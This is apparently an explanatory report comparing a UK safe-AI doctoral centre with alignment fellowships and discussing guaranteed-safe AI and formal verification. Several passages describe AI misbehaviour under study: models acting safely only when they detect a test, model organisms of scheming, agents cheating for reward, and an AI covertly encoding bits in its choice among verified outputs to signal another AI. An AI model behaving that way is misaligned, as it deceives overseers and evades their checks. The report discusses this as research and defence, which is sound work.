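Jackson spoke to current students about winning and running a research project funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. ARIA has a programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, but the centre doesn't say what Jackson's project was about or whether that programme funded it.

According to STAI CDT's *Alex Jackson*, he interrupted his undergraduate degree at King's to work for Bacs Payment Schemes, part of the system that moves money between British bank accounts. As its only research analyst, he worked on a large simulation of the retail banking market. His final-year dissertation simulated how information spread on Twitter during the 2016 American presidential election.

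Jackson's doctoral project was closer to the centre's founding idea than most. He wanted a machine to learn a person's values by discussing them, using the kind of argumentation that Elizabeth Black studies. This is difficult because people contradict themselves. Someone might tell the machine that honesty always matters more than kindness, and later approve of a comforting lie to a dying relative. The machine would point out the conflict and help the person decide which statement to give up or qualify. It could then use the resulting "moral model" to decide what to do in new situations.

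This plan deals with the inconsistency more openly than a system that learns from people's choices and averages over the contradictions. Its weakness is that a person can give a consistent account of their values and still be unhappy with what it implies in a case nobody discussed. Groups are harder still, as Jackson recognised, because their members may disagree about which values matter at all.

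### Fairness and public policy

Jorgensen's career shows the clearest path from a thesis to policy. During her placement at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, she worked on the Responsible Demographic Data project and part of a review of bias, according to STAI CDT's *Mackenzie Jorgensen on her internship* (2023). The project is relevant to the shortage of demographic data that makes bias harder to mitigate.

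Her thesis, "Mitigating Negative Impacts from Socio-Technical AI", also sorts those methods by how they make a system depend on such data, which affects whether they are lawful in Britain. She then joined the Alan Turing Institute to work on the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA). She told STAI CDT (2025) that her team was studying how people oversee AI systems already in use, and whether it is legal to alter a system's advice based on how uncertain it is.

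The second question matters when, for example, a lender's model refers an application to a member of staff whenever its prediction is uncertain. If the model was trained on few records from recent migrants, its predictions about them will be uncertain more often, and they will wait longer for an answer. The rule may therefore put them at a disadvantage without mentioning where anyone comes from, although a careful human decision could also be better for them than a fast automatic one.

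At the 2026 retreat, Jorgensen said that seeing her work make a real-world difference had influenced her choice of career. At least one current student has explored a similar career. Israel Mason-Williams won a place in 2025 on the Talos Fellowship, which prepares people for careers in European policy, according to STAI CDT's *News*.

### How many work on AI safety

The answer depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. A narrow definition covers alignment and the evaluation of frontier models (the most capable current systems), while a broad one also includes verification, fairness and explanation.

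| Definition | Graduates who meet it | Number out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | MacDermott, Ward, Willis | 3 |
| Broad | The same three, plus Brückner, Henriksen, Jorgensen and Kori | 7 |
| Current subject unknown | Bezou-Vrakatseli, Jackson, Waller | 3 |

Ward is the clearest case under the narrow definition. According to MATS, he now supervises research on subjects such as "model organisms" of scheming, which are AI models that researchers train to pursue hidden aims so that they can study the behaviour under controlled conditions. He also proposes tests of whether AI agents will cheat to get a reward, and reports on how leading AI companies monitor their own systems. MATS lists the AI Security Institute and two AI safety research non-profits, Redwood Research and LawZero, among his earlier employers.

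MacDermott also worked as a research scientist at LawZero. In January 2026 he joined the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, where programme officers normally find and assess research to fund. A count of researchers alone would leave him out, though a funder can affect far more projects than one researcher could carry out.

Willis's place in the narrow group is more debatable. The AI Security Institute funds his project, which evaluates assistants built on language models. But the project addresses harm from assistants that do what their users want at other people's expense, whereas much alignment research is about systems that don't do what anyone wants.

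Kori is the doubtful case under the broad definition, and without him the count falls to six. When he joined, STAI CDT described his project as a way for people to take part in explaining image-recognition networks. His finished thesis was about getting AI to perceive distinct objects and the relations between them, instead of just patterns. Kori thinks this makes a system's reasoning more trustworthy, and he has also published a method that explains an image classifier's decision as an exchange of arguments. But many computer vision researchers would want the same abilities for reasons unrelated to safety.

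Jackson's PhD could place him in the narrow group, depending on what ARIA funded. Waller described postdoctoral research as a way to explore different fields, so she may no longer work on fairness. Bezou-Vrakatseli's subject abroad is also unconfirmed.

Of the 18 known graduates, at least three (17%) work on AI safety in the narrow sense and at least seven (39%) in the broad sense. The shares among the ten, 30% and 70%, are probably too high for the whole group, because people who stay in safety research are easier to find. The broad definition covers nearly everything the centre trains people to do, so it mostly measures how many graduates have stayed with the subject of their PhD.

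## How does the training differ from alignment fellowships and other safety doctorates?

Ward, MacDermott and Willis all came to AI safety jobs from four-year PhDs. The usual route into alignment research in 2026 is much shorter. People take an introductory course, then perhaps a technical bootcamp of about a month, then a fellowship of about three months working on a project with an experienced researcher. None of these leads to a degree. Many people skip a step, and some take one during or after a PhD.

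### From a first course to a fellowship

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several said that a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, a training organisation, could give someone who was talented or had one to three years of relevant experience enough background in AI for jobs other than technical research. The bootcamps and most of the fellowships prepare people for technical research jobs.

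The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a bootcamp that teaches engineering skills for alignment research. Its eighth course ran in London from 25 May to 26 June 2026. After an optional week on neural network basics, participants spent a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning, and how to test what language models can do. They spent the final week on their own projects. Participants do much of the work in pairs, through programming exercises, and on one day they build GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch.

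ARENA received 571 applications for that course, and 26 people completed it. On average, their confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 out of 10 to 7.6. These self-ratings don't show how well they could do it. Participants guessed that learning the whole course alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

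Former ARENA participants have gone on to mentored fellowships, including MATS and LASR Labs (ARENA also names Pivotal). According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that summer's round was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley but also in London. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent rounds about 80% of those who applied got one.

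MATS has been growing quickly and now runs three rounds a year. For the round that starts in January 2027, it offers a $19,200 living stipend and $24,000 for computing, as well as free housing and food. Two rounds earlier, the stipend was $15,000 and the computing budget was $12,000.

LASR Labs, which is unrelated to the King's robotics team called LASR, runs a more uniform programme. Its fellows work in London for 13 weeks in teams of three or four, and each team writes one paper with a supervisor. The round that starts in January 2027 pays £15,000, up from £11,000 the previous summer. LASR Labs reports that half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Pivotal Research ran a nine-week fellowship in early 2026 that paid £6,000 to £8,000.

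### A second safety doctorate

The closest British equivalent to the London centre is the University of York's SAINTS centre, which UKRI funded in 2023 when it turned down the STaR-AI bid. York plans to admit about 12 students a year and 60 in all, and the first started in September 2024. Students come from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computing and engineering. According to York's *Frequently asked questions*, they spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, and are assessed both individually and in groups.

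York also selects students differently. Applicants to the London centre write a research proposal, but York doesn't want one and tells applicants not to look for a supervisor. According to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI*, staff assess first-stage applications without names, then invite the best candidates to an interview and round-table discussions that test how well they collaborate. Students settle their topic with supervisors only after they have an offer.

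SAINTS is part of a pilot scheme that pays students with home fee status £31,000 in 2026–27, according to AcademicJobs' *University of York Jobs*. That is about £600 a week, roughly half what LASR Labs pays, but a doctoral stipend lasts four years.

| | London centre | SAINTS | ARENA | MATS | LASR Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 years | 4 years | 4–5 weeks | 10–12 weeks, and 6–12 months more for some | 13 weeks |
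| Selection | Research proposal and interview | Expression of interest, group discussion and interview | Coding test and interview | Written answers and tests, then ranking by mentors | Skills assessment and interview |
| Who sets the topic | Supervisor or applicant, before entry | Student and supervisors, after the offer | Course staff, except for the final project | Depends on the mentor | Fellows choose among projects on offer |
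| Methods taught | Symbolic AI, ethics, responsible innovation | Safety engineering, with law and social science | Building, inspecting and testing neural networks | Mostly experiments on language models, with some theory and policy | Mostly experiments on language models |
| Funder | UKRI for the 2019–2023 intakes, now various | UKRI | Coefficient Giving | Coefficient Giving and other philanthropic funders | Coefficient Giving has given at least one grant |
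| Typical output | Thesis and papers | Thesis of 80,000 words | Exercises and a one-week project | Research project, often a paper | One team paper |
| Credential | PhD | PhD | No degree | No degree, but often a mentor's reference | No degree, but a paper |
| Destinations | Universities, start-ups and safety organisations, from partial records | No graduates due before 2028 | 6 of 26 had safety jobs arranged before they came | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | 90% of alumni have worked in the field |

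### Where the research starts

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent, built on a language model, to handle loan applications and pay out the money. A student at the London centre would probably start with a property that the agent must satisfy, such as never paying out a loan that breaks the bank's lending rules. The student could then build a shield that checks each payment against those rules. This works even if nobody understands the language model, but it prevents only the harms that the rules cover.

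The centre also tends to start from a particular use of AI. When it held its sandpit on the communications sector in April 2026, it said that much new AI safety research had yet to be applied or tested in the sectors that need it.

A fellow at MATS or LASR Labs would be more likely to start with the language model. One worry is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. To check, the fellow could give the agent 1,000 loan applications that are obviously tests and 1,000 that look real. If it broke the rules twice in the first set and 40 times in the second, the obvious tests would understate the risk by a factor of 20. The fellow might then look inside the network for activity that indicates the model has detected a test, and try to suppress that activity. Neel Nanda's research group at MATS lists this kind of work among its possible projects, and LASR Labs includes models'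 awareness of being tested among its topics.

An experiment like this can reveal a problem that nobody had thought to specify. But its result applies to one model and one set of prompts, and the next version of the model may behave differently.

LASR Labs requires every project to address a "concrete threat model", meaning an account of how AI could cause harm. It is concerned with existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, fellows in an earlier round of MATS wrote a report halfway through the program on their project's threat model and how their work would help. A threat model can include a harm that turns out not to be real, whereas the risk with a specification is that it leaves out a real harm.

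SAINTS students would bring a third tradition, safety engineering, to the bank's agent. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. York's outline bid to UKRI used the example of an AI service for cancer screening. The main claim in its safety case might be that the service won't miss more cancers than doctors working without it. That claim would depend on several others:

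- The model is accurate for the patients this hospital sees, as a trial has shown.
- Doctors check any scan the model is unsure about, as observation of the clinic has confirmed.
- Staff would notice a fall in accuracy within weeks, because they compare the model's answers with later diagnoses.

If the hospital buys a new scanner, the trial may no longer support the first claim, even though the model hasn't changed. The second claim fails if doctors come to trust the service and stop checking carefully. York's team emphasised both kinds of change in its UKRI outline, noting that people and organisations adjust their behaviour as they learn how well a system performs. York's students therefore study "dynamic" safety cases, which engineers keep up to date while the system is in use.

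A proof from one of Henriksen's verifiers could support a claim in a safety case, for instance that slight noise in a scan won't change the diagnosis. A fellow's experiment could do the same. But a safety case also has to cover matters that neither would normally address, such as whether a tired doctor will overrule the machine.

The length of the training doesn't explain these differences in method. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026) lets the student examine the inside of language models and test their behaviour, much as a fellow would. Conversely, the Alignment Research Center takes MATS fellows with strong mathematics to work on a theory of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Another MATS group studies when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and wants fellows good at philosophy and proofs. Either project would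 have suited some of the London centre's students.

York's suggested reading for applicants also begins with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei wrote with colleagues before co-founding Anthropic. The list includes York's own guidance on assuring machine learning and a paper on whether AI systems could be legal persons.

### How much choice a researcher gets

A MATS fellow's freedom depends heavily on the mentor. In a cybersecurity group, the mentors assign the project's direction and fellows decide how to carry it out. In the philosophy and mathematics group, the fellow and mentor discuss possible topics and aim to settle on one by the second week.

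In the largest group of mentors, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects at the start. Fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences, and whoever pitched a project usually becomes its main mentor. Within two weeks of arriving, a fellow can therefore be working on a problem that researchers at an AI company care about.

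Fellows at LASR Labs spend their first week comparing projects and judging which matter most. LASR Labs says that two projects done equally well can differ enormously in importance, and that learning to tell them apart often takes many years. A week can only introduce this skill, whereas a PhD student has much longer to practise it and more chance to pick a bad problem and find out why it was bad.

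### The case for a doctorate

A thirteen-week fellowship is a sixteenth as long as a four-year doctorate. The extra time can let a student work on a method's weaknesses, as Goodall did in three papers that followed the 2023 paper on shields. A fellow who had written the first paper would have needed an extension, a job or a grant to write the others.

A long project also gives better evidence that a researcher can work independently. MATS, which runs three-month fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reported that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision, and that organisations wanted to see candidates over longer periods. MATS's extension to its fellowship partly addresses this problem.

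The same interviewees expected demand for junior people who mainly run experiments to fall within two to five years, as AI does more of that work. They thought judgement about which research to do would become more valuable. A PhD may teach that judgement better than a fellowship, but someone who starts a four-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2031, after the period covered by the interviewees' forecast.

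### The case for a fellowship

ARENA says that leading methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months. For its 2026 course, it added lessons on AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. MATS can change its projects three times a year. Doctoral students can change direction too, but those who joined the London centre in 2021 had started their projects more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The models tested with the Turbulence benchmark were about two years old when Honarvar presented it in 2025.

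Fellows also work with people from the companies that build frontier models, which few university departments can offer on the same scale. But people MATS interviewed said that the work of putting safety methods into commercial models can't be studied outside those companies, because an engineer has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at everything else. The companies mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ, and an outside fellow has a better chance of getting a research post.

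Someone who finds after a 13-week fellowship that research doesn't suit them has also lost much less time than a student who finds out in the third year of a PhD. At the end of ARENA's 2026 course, 18 of its 26 participants said their career goals had changed at least partly.

The fellowships depend on a small number of philanthropic funders. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave ARENA £817,200 (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025) and LASR Labs £230,010 (Open Philanthropy, *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*). It also supports MATS. If it changed its mind about which risks matter, all three programmes could lose funding at once. Public money isn't necessarily safer, since the London centre lost its central grant after a single unsuccessful bid.

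### Does a PhD help people get hired?

There is little direct evidence, and the closest is a set of 23 interviews by MATS. Interviewees cared most about having worked with a candidate themselves or having a strong reference from a researcher they trusted, which they found more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

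The reason was a shortage of senior staff. An experienced researcher can supervise only a few juniors properly, so organisations with money to spend still turned down promising people who would need a lot of help. They wanted people who could work on their own almost immediately.

A PhD can provide both the independence and the reference, but it doesn't always. Ward's co-author Tom Everitt, of Google DeepMind, could presumably tell an employer in the field what Ward was like to work with. An equally good thesis would probably help a student less when applying to alignment organisations that don't know the student's supervisors. That student might do better than Ward with an employer that makes aircraft or medical devices.

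MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It chose the organisations itself and didn't report how candidates with and without PhDs fared. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because references from known researchers are a large part of what its fellowship provides. Respondents to Barnes's survey thought a short course wasn't enough for technical research, but that doesn't mean they thought a PhD was necessary.

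Job advertisements suggest that some kind of experience matters. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count excludes jobs that organisations fill without advertising. A PhD would help a great deal if employers treat four years of doctoral research as four years of experience, but the count doesn't show whether they do.

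### Why the success rates say little about the training

LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and MATS gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. At the London centre, only three of 18 known graduates are confirmed to work on AI safety in the narrow sense. This gap doesn't by itself show that the fellowships work better, because they choose people who already want these careers and are already good at the work. ARENA, for example, openly selects for likelihood of pursuing AI safety as well as technical ability.

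Six of ARENA's 26 participants left the five-week course with full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, and ARENA credits two of those applications to contacts made during the course.

MATS is also highly selective. According to *Where do MATS alumni go*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and about 120, or one in 18, received offers. People good enough to get in might have found safety jobs anyway, so the published success rate doesn't show how many the fellowship helped. If 65 of every 100 would have found such jobs without it, a 75% success rate would mean that it made the difference for ten. If only 20 would have, the same rate would mean that it made the difference for 55.

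It would be more informative to follow the applicants who narrowly missed out. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), from the same unsigned series, mentions about 63 people on the summer waiting list. It also found that a standard coding test influenced admissions in three earlier rounds but didn't predict how highly mentors later rated the fellows, perhaps partly because nearly everyone admitted had done well in the test and their scores varied little. Still, if selection is this imprecise, people just below the cut-off are probably much like those just above it, so a difference in their later careers would be some evidence of the fellowship's effect.

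In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were probably keener to respond. But the answers fit the interviews with employers, since much of the benefit seems to come from being known to the right people.

### Students who did both

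Israel Mason-Williams, an aligned student who started in 2024–25, has combined the PhD with two shorter programmes. The first was the Talos Fellowship, which is about policy, not alignment research. *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* (Mason-Williams, 2025) describes three months of weekly reading and debate on subjects such as how governments might regulate the computing power used for AI. The 20 fellows also spent a week in Brussels, where they met officials and practised pitching new policies.

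The fellowship led to a paper, which Mason-Williams presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. Mason-Williams had come to think that weak research standards were the biggest obstacle to good AI policy, because governments may base rules on results that nobody can reproduce. The paper recommends that AI researchers register their experiments in advance, use proper statistical tests and large enough samples, and publish negative results. Research experience probably made such specific proposals possible, and the fellowship probably led Mason-Williams to address them to policymakers.

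In 2026 Mason-Williams joined a five-month programme on how to evaluate AI systems. Coefficient Giving funded the programme, which had 40 places and more than 600 applicants. The teachers came from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, so it was closer to the alignment fellowships, although it was built around classes rather than a full-time project. In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026) reports presenting work with Microsoft Research at the final week in Valencia. The work was on how differences in models' habits affect their reasoning.

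Other students have spent part of their PhDs elsewhere without joining an alignment programme. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli and Andrei-Bogdan Balcau had placements at the Alan Turing Institute in 2024–25, under a scheme that offers placements of six or nine months, according to STAI CDT's *Insights from the Turing Enrichment Scheme* (2025).

A full alignment fellowship is harder to fit into a PhD. MATS expects 40 hours a week and reduces this to 20 only for exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments. LASR Labs is full-time and in person, so a doctoral student would normally have to pause the PhD. ARENA's five-week course is easier to manage, and eight of the 26 people who finished it in 2026 were doctoral students at the time. Some people do a fellowship first, and LASR Labs says some of its alumni are now doing AI safety research in PhD programmes.

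## Do symbolic methods make AI safer, and do their guarantees reach large models?

Nandi Schoots, from the first cohort of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, tested the centre's founding claim less than two years after starting. The claim, which the centre still makes on its website, is that people can check an explicit model, that checking it lets them guarantee that solutions based on it are safe and correct, and that this guarantee, together with reasons people can read, justifies their trust.

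*Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (Leech, Schoots and Skalse, 2020) mostly examined the first step. It compared neural networks with inductive logic programming (ILP), in which a program learns logical rules from examples. The work grew out of an AI safety research programme, according to the centre's *Nandi Schoots’ paper on the safety properties of inductive logic programming* (2021). The centre deserves only part of the credit, since Gavin Leech was the first author.

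### Learning rules from examples

An ILP program needs examples that its rule should cover, examples that it should exclude, and background knowledge. Suppose a lender has records of four borrowers:

| Borrower | Income | Earlier default | Repaid the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £40,000 | No | Yes |
| Ben | £45,000 | Yes | No |
| Cat | £25,000 | No | No |
| Dev | £38,000 | No | Yes |

The program might learn that people repay if they earn at least £30,000 and have never defaulted. This rule covers Ann and Dev and excludes Ben and Cat.

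Suppose the lender approves exactly the people who fit this rule, and wants to prove that it will never approve anybody who has defaulted. A checking program starts by assuming that the lender has approved someone who has defaulted. The rule says that anyone approved has never defaulted, which contradicts the assumption, so no possible applicant who has defaulted can be approved. In the worst case this kind of checking is very hard for both logic programs and neural networks, but Leech and colleagues say it is often easy in practice for the rules that ILP produces.

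They compared the two methods on six properties:

| Property | ILP | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing a requirement | Users can add it to the background knowledge as a logical statement | Training usually only discourages violations |
| Robustness to changed input | Renaming or repeating examples rarely matters, but one false example can change the whole result | Small random changes often do no harm, but hostile ones can |
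| Control over what it learns | Users can limit the form and length of the rules | Designers choose the architecture, but nobody fully understands what else steers learning |
| Verification | Often easy in practice | Feasible only for networks of limited size |
| Editing afterwards | Users add or delete a rule | Changing one behaviour precisely is difficult |
| Transparency | People can read the rules | Researchers have to reconstruct the reasons |

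ILP does better on most of these, though several of its advantages have exceptions. For example, some ILP programs that can handle errors in the data treat requirements as preferences and may break them.

The robustness result is the hardest to reconcile with the founding claim. If a clerk wrongly records that Ben repaid, the simplest rule that fits the table loses its condition about defaults and becomes "people repay if they earn at least £30,000". The new rule is as readable and easy to verify as the old one, but it is worse. One bad record would probably change a network trained on thousands of loans very little.

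*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) tried to combine the advantages of neural networks and inductive logic programming (ILP) by using neural network training methods to learn logical rules. The system handled wrong labels better than traditional ILP on 20 small tasks. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) still described ILP as an unresolved challenge.

A bigger limitation is that ILP needs its data in symbols. A rule can use a fact such as "Ben has defaulted", but a neural network usually has to interpret a photograph first, and the rules then depend on the network being right. Leech and colleagues found that ILP lagged far behind neural networks on almost every task, including problems in chemistry where it used to do well. They said this might partly reflect effort, since they counted only about 130 ILP researchers worldwide, compared with about 420 researchers at a single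 deep-learning laboratory. They also thought that hybrids of ILP and neural networks would tend to lose the properties that made ILP attractive.

So the first step of the argument holds for explicit models, but most AI systems that people worry about aren't explicit models.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Joar Skalse, the third author of the ILP paper, went on to help write the most ambitious modern version of the centre's claim. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees about an AI system that nobody can read. Their design has three parts:

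- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a reliable bound on the risk, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, and the specification requires the level to stay between 20 and 100. It is now 60. The world model doesn't try to predict how much water the town will use. It assumes only that people will draw between 5 and 15 cubic metres an hour. If the AI proposes to pump in 10 an hour, then after $n$ hours the level must satisfy

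$$60 - 5n \;\le\; \text{level} \;\le\; 60 + 5n.$$

Both limits hold for up to eight hours, so the verifier can approve the plan for that long. The verifier doesn't need to examine the AI's internal workings, even if the AI is a network with a trillion weights.

This is an important change from King's 2019 argument, in which the explicit model was the solution itself, such as a set of lending rules. Here people write an explicit model of the tank and leave the AI as it is. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI's surroundings are often easier to describe than the AI itself. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

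They grade each part on a scale according to how much safety it would give. They don't discuss the centre's research, but their descriptions suggest roughly where it would fall:

| Part | Low on the scale | High on the scale | Work from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 4: a model proved to agree with the laws of physics | Goodall's learned models of Atari games, level 1 |
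| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 7: everything people might want, in every context | Goodall's rule for Seaquest, level 3 |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 10: a proof short enough for people to check | Honarvar's Turbulence, level 3; Henriksen's verifiers, level 9 |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Henriksen's verifiers qualify, but they only prove facts about a network's outputs, such as that its answer won't change. To prove what happens in the world as a result, they would need a world model.

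### What ARIA has done with the idea

David Dalrymple launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI at ARIA, the public agency that also funded Alex Jackson's project. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its three strands were to build languages and tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs; to train AI systems to use those tools; and to try the results in industry. Dalrymple hoped the demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's outputs as the verifier checks the pumping plan.

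Nine teams had funding for the third strand in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the programme's teams studied the supply of medicines. It interviewed more than 80 people in the business, built mathematical models of how supplies move, and is now working with companies to develop products.

The plan then changed twice. The programme dropped its second strand just before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly that they would soon be able to use the tools without special training. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

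ARIA later cancelled the second phase of industrial trials and turned to cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. They will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also funded 22 projects on the underlying theory, of which 15 are still active, including one on certifying AI agents. A project on verifying neural networks has closed.

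ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method. Still, the programme has moved towards problems where the method works best. A programming language has exact rules, so much of the world model needed to verify software already exists. With this change, most of the new money is for guarantees about software that AI helps to write or check, rather than guarantees about how a powerful AI system will behave.

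### When the model doesn't match the world

A guarantee about the water tank applies only to the model of the tank. If a main bursts and 45 cubic metres drain away in an hour, the level falls below 20, and the proof does not cover that case.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this objection using the example of NASA's Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that the landing software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

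Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be incomplete without being wrong. The range of 5 to 15 cubic metres an hour leaves out nearly everything about the town, but the proof holds as long as the real figure stays within that range. Engineers can choose a wider range to be safer, though fewer plans will then be approved. They can also add a monitor that compares the real level with the model and hands control to a simple backup system when the two differ. The monitor would detect the burst main, but whether it did so in time would depend on how fast the tank emptied.

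Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubt about the model carries over into the guarantee. If the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error each hour, the formula gives a guarantee of 99.2% for the eight-hour plan but only about 0.02% for a year (8,760 hours). A 99% guarantee for the year would require a chance of error below about one in 870,000 an hour. The real risk may be much lower than the formula implies, because many errors in a model do no harm, but someone would have to show that. The shields in Goodall's research have the same weakness when they rely on a learned model.

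Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only replaces the question of whether the AI is safe with the question of whether the model is accurate. He would prefer people to study specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a good answer when the assumptions are few and an expert can dispute them. For example, a water engineer can say whether 15 cubic metres an hour is too low. The answer is much less convincing for a model of a whole economy, because no expert could check more than a small part of it.

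Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She recommends the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, because it seems impossible to formally define safety for something as open as conversation.

### Deciding what counts as harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone has to write the specification. "Never cause harm" is too vague to prove, and a precise substitute may leave out what matters. Jorgensen's simulated lender could satisfy an exact definition of fairness and still leave Black applicants worse off.

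Advocates of guaranteed safety want proof that the machines laboratories use to make DNA to order can't make anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require physically simulating all 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. In 2022, the leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof that DNA is safe for humans would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

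Ammann proposes proving the narrower claim that a virus can't get into human cells. A program would compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the DNA if any pair might let the virus in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable for a cautious rule. She admits that even this is beyond current methods.

It's a much more reasonable goal, but a different one. DNA can also do harm without a virus to carry it, for example if someone inserts it into a cell with a gene-editing tool, as Dickson mentions. A correct proof about viruses would not cover that case, so anyone who relies on the proof has to know what it leaves out.

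Leech and colleagues suggested using ILP to help specify what counts as unsafe. People often find it easier to recognise unsafe behaviour than to define it, so they could label examples as safe or unsafe and have an ILP program generate a rule that separates them. They would then read and correct the rule before anyone used it as a specification. For a warehouse robot, the rule might be that moving is unsafe when a person is within two metres, and a safety officer could see at once that it ignores people on ladders. This suits ILP, but it works only for concepts that people can express in symbols. Leech and colleagues doubted that anybody could fully encode human values in logic, since people disagree about them and apply them differently in different contexts.

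### Checking the output of a network too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds also says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verifiers. The largest network in the experiments by Kouvaros and colleagues had 21.8 million weights. Hatfield-Dodds also considers rounding errors a serious gap, and VeriNet's proofs don't fully cover them.

This is a serious objection to verifying the network itself, but not to checking only the plan, as the verifier does in the water tank case. A guarantee can therefore cover a very large model's output if people can calculate the output's effects, as they can for a pumping schedule or a computer program. It can't cover medical or personal advice in the same way, because the effects depend on who reads the advice and what they do.

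Even when its output is checked, an AI could hide a message in it. If 1,024 different pumping schedules would pass the check, the AI's choice among them could carry up to 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, perhaps to another AI system that watches the pump. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, for example the cheapest safe schedule with ties settled by a fixed rule. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Many useful tasks have no single correct answer, so she would also accept a limit on the number of bits the choice can carry.

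For a system that has to act continuously, Ammann describes a design much like Goodall's later shields, in which a simple backup controller takes over while it can still keep the system safe. Nobody has a good backup controller for most of the tasks people now give language models.

### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification used to take a huge amount of work. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) says that verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. The results could be impressive, though. An American military research programme used verified software in a helicopter, and expert hackers failed to break it.

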